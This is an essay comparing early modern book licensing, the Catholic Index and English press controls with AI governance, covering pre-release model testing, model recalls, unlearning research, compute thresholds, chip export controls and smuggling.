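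Testers have far more time for each model than licensers had for each publication. Developers release dozens of frontier models a year, compared with 1,500 or more publications in the Act's first year, so a government can assign a team to each model for weeks. This advantage would shrink if every update needed a new review, or if the rules covered ordinary products, as they do in China, where the regulator accepted 238 services in 2024.

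### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

An examiner can refuse something harmless or approve something dangerous. Moving the threshold for approval usually reduces one error and increases the other. Anthropic's new classifier, a small-scale example, stopped more misuse but also hindered more programmers. A better test can reduce both errors, which is the main reason to spend money on testing.

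The careers of two English licensers suggest that officials have more reason to fear wrongly approving something than wrongly refusing it. Thomas Macaulay's *History of England* tells how James Fraser, a licenser under William III, had to leave his post in 1692 after he passed a book denying that Charles I had written the royalist classic *Eikon Basilike*. His successor, Edmund Bohun, was a Tory who made enemies by refusing Whig books. One of them, Charles Blount, wrote an anonymous pamphlet claiming that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest, an opinion that Bohun was known to hold and most of Parliament detested. Bohun licensed it in January 1693. The Commons had the pamphlet burned, and Bohun lost his job within days.

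An official who clears a model that later helps someone shut down a power grid can expect worse than a licenser who approved the wrong book. If the official refuses a harmless model, most of the people who would have benefited will never know. This gives examiners a reason to be too strict, although the June suspension of Fable shows that a large company can push back. Fable was already on sale, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so its disappearance was news around the world. A start-up that failed a secret review before its first launch would have no customers to complain on its behalf.

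A chaplain licensing five new titles every working day would have had to skim, making him likely to miss dangerous passages and object to innocent ones. In practice, most printers never sent him their books, so dangerous books most often got through because nobody had examined them. A government that reviews a few dozen models can be far more thorough, but each mistake matters more. One wrongful refusal can deprive a whole country of a tool, and if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model after a wrongful approval, nobody can recall every copy.

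A good examiner can use discretion to reduce both errors, by stopping a danger that no rule covers or passing a useful model that narrowly fails a crude test. But discretion also lets an examiner punish a company for its politics, as some of Anthropic's supporters suspected in June, or give in to a powerful patron, as L'Estrange did over Marvell's satire. Fixed thresholds leave less room for favours but make it easier for developers to train models to the test.

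Keeping the test questions secret therefore reduces wrongful approvals, but keeping the decision secret does not. Anyone who thought a licensed book was seditious could find L'Estrange's name at the front and know whom to blame. But the public cannot see who cleared GPT-5.6 for general release or why, and outside researchers who suspect that the government has approved a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one have no findings to check.

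## The Index of Prohibited Books and the recall of AI models

English licensers worked mostly on manuscripts. The Catholic Church also examined books before printing, but its Index dealt largely with books that people already owned or could buy. According to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*, church law called examination beforehand *censura praevia* and prohibition afterwards *censura repressiva*. A government that discovers a danger in a model already on the market has to rely on the second kind. How much it can achieve depends mainly on whether the developer still holds the only copy of the weights.

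### How the Church acted on books in print

Pope Paul IV's 1559 Index condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were included only because their authors had left the Catholic faith, according to Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) in *Freedom of the Press?*. After printers and booksellers protested, a papal commission issued a revised Index in 1564. It named heretical authors and banned everything they had written or would write. It also listed anonymous works and particular titles by authors still in the Church. The seventh of its ten general rules banned obscene books without defining obscenity.

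A body in Rome called the Congregation of the Index later managed the list, and even its members could have their own books on it. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, mention Jacobus Hyacinthus Serry, a Paduan professor who belonged to the Congregation and had several of his works on the Index.

Theologians, jurists and other scholars could get the Church's permission to consult prohibited books for their studies. For everyone else, expurgation could make a book lawful again. A censor listed the passages to remove, and owners and printers then had to cut them. EBSCO's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* warns that people often confuse the list of these cuts, the *Index Expurgatorius*, with the list of banned books.

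Expurgation fell behind because it took much more work than prohibition and presses kept producing new books. The Church could ban an author in one line, but to correct his books somebody had to read them all and decide what to cut. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) describes the process as long and highly unpredictable, so a publisher could not tell when he might sell a suspended title. A Catholic Herald review of Robin Vose's history of the Index says the task was so hopeless that the reader almost sympathises with the authorities. In Spain the lists grew too bulky for inspectors to consult when they visited bookshops and ships, according to the University of Notre Dame, and by the eighteenth century no single volume could hold all the condemned titles.

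Enforcement also depended on local rulers. Rome held that the Index bound all Catholics without any government's consent. Bavaria, Portugal and what is now Belgium adopted the ten rules of 1564 by royal edict, but France and most of Germany did not accept them. Spain adopted the rules but kept its own Inquisition's lists. The pope's representative in Brussels preferred the 1564 edition to later ones because it left more decisions to local clergy, according to Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*.

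Venice, one of the largest printing centres in Europe, drew up lists of prohibited books in 1549 and 1554 but enforced neither. It enforced the Roman list of 1559 because it needed the pope as an ally. From 1569 inspectors could enter printers' shops and warehouses, and within two years they had seized thousands of books. Judges usually imposed fines below the legal range of 50 to 100 ducats, so the loss of stock often hurt more than the fine. One printer lost about 24,000 ducats when Venice burned copies of the Talmud in 1553.

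### Did banned works disappear?

Becker and colleagues matched the names on sixteenth-century indexes with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they calculated how often a city's presses printed a banned author in the decades before and after the index appeared. They subtracted the change for authors not on the index. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any rise or fall in printing that affected both groups. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ban.

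The table gives the chance that a city within 500 kilometres printed a given banned author in a given decade, and how many percentage points that chance changed after the list.

| List | Chance before | Change, all cities | Change inside the list's jurisdiction | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
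| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The Paris list therefore cut the printing of banned authors by about two-thirds. The fall inside Venetian territory can exceed 1.9 points because 1.9 is the average starting figure for the whole region. The result for Rome is weaker, partly because presses were already printing its banned authors slightly more than others before 1559. For Spain, Becker and colleagues found almost no change, and suggest that the Inquisition had suppressed such books long before it issued a list. They describe all the Spanish estimates as insignificant in their text, although they mark several as statistically significant in their table.

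The Venetian figure probably measures two lists together. It would be puzzling if it measured only the list of 1549, because Venice never enforced that list. But even the shortest period that Becker and colleagues examined runs to 1568, so it includes nine years of the Roman list, which Venice did enforce.

The study measures new printing, not reading. Comino and colleagues matched more than 90 percent of the books on the Italian indexes to a catalogue of editions that survive in at least one copy. The Index made banned books scarcer and harder to reprint, but rarely destroyed a title. Later lists also had no measurable effect on how often presses printed the Protestant reformers they named, compared with reformers they didn't name. But the lists of Rome and Parma did reduce the printing of other authors, many of them Catholics.

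### Safer subjects and departures

The best evidence on whether the Index changed what people wrote and published next comes from Venice. Comino and colleagues followed 27 family firms that published both before 1540 and after 1575. Between 1520 and 1547, eighteen of them had published at least one book that later appeared on an index. Such books made up only about 3.5 percent of those firms' output on average.

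Until 1558 the eighteen exposed firms held roughly steady relative to the other nine. After 1559 they published 6.6 fewer new editions a year than expected from that earlier relationship, a fall of 49 percent. With only 27 firms the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12. The gap was still 6.3 editions when Comino and colleagues left out all the banned titles, so most of the loss was in books the Church had not prohibited.

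The figure of 49 percent overstates the harm to the exposed firms, because their competitors gained from it. Comino and colleagues use German and Swiss publishers as a comparison, and attribute about half of the gap to a decline among exposed firms and half to growth among the others. On that basis, the exposed firms lost roughly a third of the output they would otherwise have had. There were twice as many exposed firms as unexposed ones, so the growth of the nine unexposed firms replaced only about half of the lost output.

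The decline was sharpest in Italian-language literature. Exposed firms published fewer living authors, even among those no index named. Braida reports in *Literature in the Hands of Censors* that the novel struggled to become established in Italy under church censorship, and that publishers put false dates on editions of Ovid and Catullus.

Comino and colleagues suggest three causes: publishers could not easily switch to unfamiliar subjects, they could not predict the next ban, and a banned title damaged their reputation with authors and customers. The data are not sufficient to separate these causes. But firms with many banned titles did not suffer noticeably more than firms with a few, which fits fear of further bans and damage to reputation better than the direct loss of sales.

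Blasutto and de la Croix tried to estimate how much the Index harmed Italian scholarship as a whole. They gathered data on 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted the editions of each scholar's work in modern library catalogues. At first, the censored scholars were far more prolific than the rest. That gap later narrowed, and the share of scholars with a censored work fell from 11 to 5 percent. Able people seem to have moved to safer work. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a talented Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics for church law.

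To estimate the effect of censorship, they built a mathematical model in which each generation learns from the best books it can find and adds new ideas. Printers choose between conformist and "revolutionary" books, and the Church removes some of the revolutionary ones. The model fits the Italian data best if the Church removed 18 percent of them. In the model, without any censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher by 1680–1749, which means a typical scholar would have had at least four times as many publications. About half of the effect comes from the move into conformist work.

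This estimate is counterfactual and depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, revolutionary ideas are better than conformist ones and build on each other over generations, so a modest rate of censorship produces a huge loss. Alternative versions of the model give figures from 27 to 59 percent. Blasutto and de la Croix also test rival explanations and find that Italy's economic decline accounts for only about a quarter as much as censorship does. The model reproduces Britain's rise fairly well when they set censorship to zero, but Britain had press licensing for much of that period, so it is an odd example of a country without censorship.

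The evidence that thinkers moved away is the weakest. Becker and colleagues compared the birthplaces and places of death of 3,670 notable people from a German biographical dictionary. Among 129 larger cities of the Holy Roman Empire, a city gained about one more notable immigrant a decade for every 500 or so banned editions it printed. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022) concludes that the Church lost creative people as a result. That may be true, but a tolerant city could attract both scholars and printers, and some of the scholars probably wrote the banned books. The 2021 paper also linked printing banned books to faster city growth, but the summary of a 2023 draft by Becker and colleagues omits this claim.

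### Withdrawing a model and recalling its weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It can also alter the model for everyone. When Fable 5 became available again, a new filter screened every user's requests. No censor of print, including the Church, could withdraw or expurgate every copy of a book at once.

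A mistaken recall of a hosted model is also more complete than a mistaken book ban. A reader in Venice might keep a condemned book behind a cupboard, and later generations could recover it. Users of a hosted model have no copy to keep, and researchers who relied on it can no longer repeat their experiments. But a developer that saves the weights can restore the model within minutes, whereas nobody could restore the books burned in the Piazza San Marco.

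Once a developer has released a model's weights, they are harder to recall than the books the Church banned. A Venetian edition usually ran to between 800 and 1,000 copies, and anyone who wanted more needed a press. Anyone with a computer can copy weights exactly, at almost no cost. Altered copies are also harder to find. An inspector could recognise a banned book with a false title page by reading it, but a website that identifies a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, can recognise only exact copies, because any change to the weights changes the code.

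An order against released weights would still have some effect. The developer could end the downloads, and large hosting companies would probably comply. As Becker and colleagues found for print, fewer copies would probably be openly available inside the jurisdiction, but others would survive elsewhere. That might be enough for a model that helps careless people do harm, but not for one that a determined group wants to use as a weapon.

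### Reading permits and tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Church issued reading permits for a similar reason. Theologians had to read Luther to refute him, just as security engineers have to find a software flaw to repair it.

A developer that hosts its model can supervise users much more closely than the Church could supervise readers. A scholar with a permit had the whole book and could lend it or copy passages. The developer can record requests, limit what each user may do and cancel access. The developer loses this control if it gives vetted users the weights, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked in 2023.

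Permits also favour people whom the authority already trusts. A university professor or a large security company can show credentials more easily than a self-taught programmer. None of the three quantitative studies measures how much the Church's permits reduced the damage to scholarship. They do suggest that permits could help only so much, because a scholar with a permit could read a banned book but could not safely publish work that built on it.

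### Expurgating a model

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, but the removal is harder to check than a cut in a printed book. A censor can see on the page that a line is gone, whereas a model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, and the model may still contain information that its answers no longer include.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether "unlearning", extra training intended to erase certain facts, actually removes them from a model. They retrained unlearned models on some of those facts and asked about others, which nobody could guess from the ones supplied. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. Unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, and anyone who holds the weights can do this kind of retraining.

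Two results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had gone through unlearning. The copy learned the permitted abilities but much less of the hidden knowledge. In small-scale tests, it resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never seen the material, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch.

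In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, over ten times as much as earlier methods, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, such as through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be able to infer the missing facts from ordinary biology.

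Filtering training data avoids the delay that defeated the Church's expurgators, since software can sort texts far faster than a friar could read them. But filtering has to happen before training, so it can't change a model that people have already downloaded. Even if the developer publishes a new version trained on filtered data, anyone who wants the old one will keep it.

### What the costs of the Index can predict

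The Venetian study is the most useful of the three for AI policy because so little of the exposed firms' output was on the lists, which shows that a rule aimed at a few products can have large effects on lawful ones. If developers cannot tell which abilities will get a model blocked, they may avoid useful work in nearby fields, such as vaccine design or software repair. The unpublished American review criteria create this uncertainty. A published threshold would reduce it, and developers below the threshold would have less reason to be cautious.

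The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI models. Comino and colleagues studied publishers who specialised in certain subjects and risked excommunication, while a large AI developer sells one general product and can drop a risky ability without losing most of its customers. The 43 percent figure in Blasutto and de la Croix comes from about two centuries of bans on ideas that later scholars needed. A rule that kept nerve gas instructions out of a model would remove little that other research builds on. A ban on all advanced models, or a filter that removed most of virology, would be much more like the Italian case.

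The effects on competition are also hard to predict. In Venice the three largest firms of the 1540s had all published books that the Church later banned, and by the 1580s three firms with no such titles had taken their place. After 1559, about 7 new firms entered the market each year, up from 5.5. So, unlike the English limit on master printers, the ban did not protect the market leaders. A rule against dangerous models might likewise fall hardest on the leading developers, since they build the most capable models, though they can also best afford to comply.

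All three studies measure the losses the bans caused, and none estimates what the bans prevented. Paul IV would have regarded the fall in banned printing as a success, while most modern readers see it as a loss because they do not believe that heresy harmed anyone. Many of the same readers would welcome a ban that kept working instructions for causing a pandemic out of circulation. To judge such a ban, they would need an estimate of how likely the pandemic was without it, which they could not get from sixteenth-century publication counts.

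## Control of presses and control of AI chips

A government that bans a book after publication has to track down the copies. English governments also tried to control the equipment used to print books. From 1586 anyone with a press had to register it, and by 1637 the limits extended to the workshops that cast metal type. Some AI policy proposals likewise focus on the chips that train and run models, because officials can find and count machines more easily than texts or files.

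### Why officials watched the equipment

Parliament declared in the preamble to the 1662 Act that "no surer meanes can be advised" against sedition than limiting the number of presses (*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, British History Online). A hand press took up much of a room, made noise, and needed workers who might reveal it. Archer-Parré, in *Appropriating Printing*, notes that even in the eighteenth century the size and cost of the equipment kept most amateurs from printing at home. Members of the royal family used a portable press in 1713, but a London engraver did not advertise one to the public until 1769.

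A press was useless without type, and printing a book took many thousands of pieces. Early printers had often cast their own, but by 1637 type-founding was largely a separate trade. In his 1900 history of English printing, Henry Plomer counts only three foundries of note in London in the second half of the seventeenth century. An official who watched three or four workshops could in principle learn who was buying type. But English type was poor, and printers imported their best type from Holland, according to the Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911).

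### The limits of 1637 and 1662

The Act of 1662 copied most of its numbers from the Star Chamber decree of 1637.

| Rule | Decree of 1637 | Act of 1662 |
|---|---|---|
| Master printers | 20, each named in the decree | 20, to be reached as existing printers died or left |
| Exempt from that limit | King's printers and university printers | The same, plus a press at York and John Streater |
| Presses per master printer | 2, or 3 for a man who had been Master or Upper Warden of the Stationers' Company | The same |
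| Apprentices per master printer | 3 for a man who had held those offices, 2 for other senior members, 1 for the rest | The same |
| Type founders | 4, each named | 4 |
| Apprentices per founder | 2 | 3, 2 or 1, by rank |
| Bond to print only licensed books | £300, within ten days | £300, before starting |
| Penalty for not reporting a press | Prison and any other punishment the court chose | £5 |

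These limits also protected established printers from competition, which is partly why the Stationers had lobbied for them. Under both measures, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London could let a printer use extra presses for a special public occasion.

The duty to report became stricter over time. The decree of 1586, an extract of which is reproduced with the *Proclamation against Erroneous Books (1530)*, gave an owner ten days after setting up a press to tell the Company. Later rules required the owner to give notice beforehand, and also required a landlord to give notice before letting a house, vault or cellar for printing. Type founders and importers of type had to name their customers in advance, as did the makers of presses. A secret printer therefore had to keep several people from telling the Company. Half of the £5 penalty went to whoever sued, which could give people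 a financial reason to inform.

The powers of search changed too. Under the decree of 1637, in Rushworth's text, the Company's officers could search without a constable. Two master printers chosen by the bishops could also search, and offenders went before the bishops instead of a justice of the peace. Both the decree and the Act provided for the destruction of the press and type used to print a book without the printer's name.

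### Counting the printers

The official limits rarely matched the size of the trade. The Stationers' Company limited the City of London to nineteen presses in 1615. In 1649, sixty printers in London and the universities gave bonds not to print seditious books. Only three of the twenty printers named in the 1637 decree were among them, though a son or widow had taken over from three more. An Act of the 1650s, also on British History Online, let the Council of State decide which printing houses could continue and how many presses each could have.

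L'Estrange counted sixty printers and about 160 apprentices in London in the early 1660s. Nipps appears to have a similar number in mind when she says that perhaps three times the permitted twenty presses were in use. But the Act's limit of twenty applied to master printers, each of whom could keep two or three presses, so it would eventually have allowed more than forty presses. Parliament had also let existing masters carry on, so the sixty printers were not breaking the law merely by staying in business. The number of apprentices is stronger evidence of evasion, because it averaged nearly three per printer and only men who had led the Company were allowed three.

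According to Child, the number of master printers had fallen to thirty-five by 1668, partly because of the plague of 1665 and partly because of the Great Fire of 1666. L'Estrange reported that the plague had killed eighty printers, a figure that must include workmen. Plomer finds that the fire permanently ruined only eight printing businesses. Even so, disease and fire probably did more than the Act to reduce the number of printers.

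Officials surveyed every printing house in London in July 1668. The largest belonged to James Fletcher, who had five presses, thirteen workmen and two apprentices. Thomas Roycroft had four presses. Both men were over the legal limit unless the bishops had given them special permission. Four years earlier, they had served on the jury that convicted John Twyn of treason. Twyn had kept within the limit, with two presses that he used at night.

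The survey also identified three men who had set up as printers since the Act. L'Estrange threatened to prosecute them, but one, John Darby, kept working for many years and printed Marvell's *The Rehearsal Transpros'd*. The government knew where Darby's press was and who owned it, but did not close it. Plomer concludes that printers openly ignored the Act and that new men set up presses every year. He wrongly thought that the Act had lapsed after 1665, but his examples of evasion do not depend on that date.

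Enforcement was sometimes stronger. In 1675 a court convicted a scrivener, a man who copied documents for a living, of printing scandalous libels and of being "a pretended printer". It fined and imprisoned him and barred him from printing for three years, the Act's penalty for a first offence. Nipps also describes how officers searched Marmaduke Johnson's premises and took a run of an almanac called *Poor Robin*. They complained that it infringed the Company's exclusive right to almanacs.

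L'Estrange recognised that limiting the number of printers could cause illegal printing. Printers without lawful work, he wrote, "are forced to play the knaves in corners, or want bread". He proposed fining the booksellers who had profited from seditious books and using some of the money to support printers who lost their businesses. Parliament instead relied on the rule that masters had to hire unemployed journeymen.

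### From chip design to data centre

The standard argument for controlling AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares compute with a developer's other main needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds, and people can take their knowledge with them. But chips are physical objects, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of them.

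Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is a practical chokepoint. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. It is excludable, meaning a government or seller can keep chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies controlling the hardest steps.

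That supply chain starts with chip design, which Nvidia leads. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most advanced chips, using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds those machines. Other firms supply fast memory and assemble the chips into servers, and data-centre operators connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Many developers rent this capacity from cloud companies instead of owning it.

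A government can intervene at several of these points. It can require export licences for lithography machines or finished chips, make cloud companies report large customers, or require owners of large clusters to register them. It can also attach legal duties to training runs above a compute threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would at 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU AI Act does at 10²⁵.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to the old registration of presses. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training certain large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

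Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power in a few governments or companies, and they do not consider every such measure desirable. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing any controls regularly, because a sensible threshold may become outdated within a few years.

### Scoring the hand press

The hand press does less well on the same four criteria.

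| Criterion | Hand press | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Medium: bulky and noisy, but one could fit in a cellar | High for a large cluster, low for a single chip |
| Excludability | Medium: officials could destroy a press, but a joiner and a smith could make another | High for new chips, lower once a buyer can resell them or rent them out |
| Quantifiability | High for the number of presses, low for what they printed | High for the amount of computation, low for its purpose |
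| Concentrated supply | Low for presses; high for English type, but Dutch type was available | High |

The biggest difference is that an offender needed only one press, but would need thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model. One press could print a whole edition of a seditious pamphlet, so officials who found fifty-nine presses out of sixty might still miss the one printing it. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 years on one chip, or three months on about 32,000 chips. An inspector could miss a few hundred chips and still be fairly sure that nobody was secretly doing a training run of that size.

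This advantage applies only to training. Someone who has the weights of a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it, and can run a small model on a home computer. Controlling large clusters is therefore a much better way to prevent someone from training a dangerous model than to stop people from using a copy.

A count of machines also does not show how their owners use them. Twyn's two presses would have passed an inspection on an ordinary afternoon. A data centre using 32,000 chips to train a weather model looks much like one using them to train a system for cyberattacks, unless the operator discloses what its customers are doing.

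### Export rules and smuggled chips

The English limits applied to presses inside the country, whereas American chip controls apply mostly to exports and so restrict foreign buyers more than American developers. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just under the licensing threshold, and the department tightened the rules a year later.

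The policy loosened in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If each of those chips matched an H100, together they would be enough for about 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. With approvals on this scale, the US government is no longer relying on scarcity to hold back Chinese developers.

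Smuggling also weakens the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know so little about it. They also reported that the export bureau had only one enforcement officer for all of Southeast Asia, through which many of the chips were thought to pass.

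In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Printers of illegal books had similarly put a false name or city on the title page.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite the New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American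 exporters can sell them. If the allegations are true, the delay resembles what happened in the survey of 1668, when officials identified Darby and left him in business.

A developer can also rent restricted chips instead of smuggling them. Export rules long focused on where a chip went, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap. Members of Congress have also tried to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

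### Checking where a chip is

The Stationers had to send searchers to find a press, but a chip connected to the internet can help prove its own location. Brass and Aarne (2024) describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

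A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner claims, but it cannot locate a missing one. A chip that stops replying might be in China, in storage or broken. Officials would have to decide which of these chips to investigate, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could reply from a different machine.

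Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to verify the location of its chips. In late 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where their chips were. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that members of Congress want to attach to the defence bill, would legally require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad.

Location checks would help against a dealer who diverts a shipment, but they would not stop a Chinese developer from renting time on a chip that is where its owner says it is. They therefore need to be paired with rules that make cloud companies identify their customers. Those rules are more intrusive, since an official who knows who rents a cluster, when and for how long can learn a good deal about a company's research.

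### What efficiency does to a compute threshold

Printing technology hardly changed while the English limits were in force. Plomer finds no change in the character of the trade during the second half of the seventeenth century, so a limit of two presses allowed about as much printing in 1695 as in 1637. A compute threshold is less stable because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation.

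If a capability needs C₀ FLOP of training today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C₀/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table uses a C₀ of 10²⁶ and assumes a three-month training run and the same H100 performance as before.

| Yearly improvement, g | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed after two years | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3,500 | 3.1 |
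| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 880 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²³ | about 120 | 1.2 |

After two years at the slowest rate, the model would still need a cluster that is hard to hide. At the fastest rate, the chips would fit in a few server racks. By then a developer could also use older chips, which are slower but easier to buy second-hand. Archer-Parré notes that illicit printers likewise often used obsolete machines, because these were cheap and sometimes almost impossible to trace, although most of her evidence for this comes from the twentieth century.

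The best-known estimate of g, about 2.8, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares models published between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted text, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, also gives higher estimates than earlier work. A g of 6 is therefore a plausible fast case. The figure of 16 is better treated as a stress test for a policy than as a forecast.

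The average rate of efficiency improvement may not apply to models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many individual improvements on small models and found that they explained only a small part of the measured progress. Most of the gain came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, efficiency has improved much more slowly for someone with a small cluster than the average rate suggests.

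Efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how efficiency gains let more people reach a given level of ability, but also let everyone do more with the compute they already have. Suppose a leading developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower uses 10²⁵. With g at 3, after two years the follower can achieve what would once have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the leader's old level. A leader still using 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve what would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶, so it is still ten times ahead. New capabilities would therefore tend to appear first on the largest clusters, then spread.

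Followers also benefit from the leaders' work. They can read about methods that took many expensive experiments to find, and they can train a small model on a large model's answers. Some of the measured improvement in efficiency may therefore depend on frontier developers continuing to build large models. If a government stopped them, smaller developers might improve more slowly than assumed in the table.

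A threshold on training compute can still miss important risks because it excludes compute used after the main training run. Developers now use a great deal of compute at that stage, including when a model works through a problem before answering. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter, which regulators could use to choose which models to test but not to determine whether a model was dangerous.

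Legislators could lower the threshold each year as efficiency improves. At a g of 6, the threshold for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and the rule would then cover many companies and perhaps some universities. If legislators left the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would still cover the newest and most expensive models, but cheaper models with today's most worrying abilities would go unexamined. On the table's figures, a fixed threshold therefore gives a government one to three years to find out what a new capability can do and prepare for its spread.

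## Foreign presses and foreign open-weight models

English limits on presses applied only in England. A printer in Antwerp or Leiden needed no licence from the Archbishop of Canterbury, and English exiles used foreign presses for books that few London shops would risk printing. A national licence for AI would have the same gap. If the United States licensed only its own developers, Americans, as well as anyone who wanted to attack an American hospital, could still download a Chinese model that no American official had examined.

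### Books made abroad for a closed market

The trade in foreign-printed books is older than English licensing. William Tyndale's English New Testament was printed in Worms in 1526, and merchants carried copies to England among their other cargo. The Bishop of London, Cuthbert Tunstall, tried to buy up the stock in Antwerp and burn it. According to the chronicler Edward Hall, the merchant who acted for Tunstall was Tyndale's friend, and Tyndale spent the bishop's money on a corrected edition. Hall sympathised with the reformers and may have embellished the story, but buying the books to burn them clearly risked paying for more to be printed.

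Governments sometimes managed to act against a press abroad. From 1617 two English puritans, William Brewster and Thomas Brewer, ran a press at Leiden. In 1619 copies of *Perth Assembly*, an attack on James I's changes to the Scottish church, reached Scotland, reportedly in wine casks. James's ambassador traced the book to Leiden and pressed the Dutch authorities, who arrested Brewer and seized the type. Brewster went into hiding and sailed on the *Mayflower* the next year. The people who carried books into England were easier to punish. In 1638 the Star Chamber sentenced John Lilburne, later a leader of the radical Levellers, to be whipped and pilloried for bringing in puritan books from Holland.

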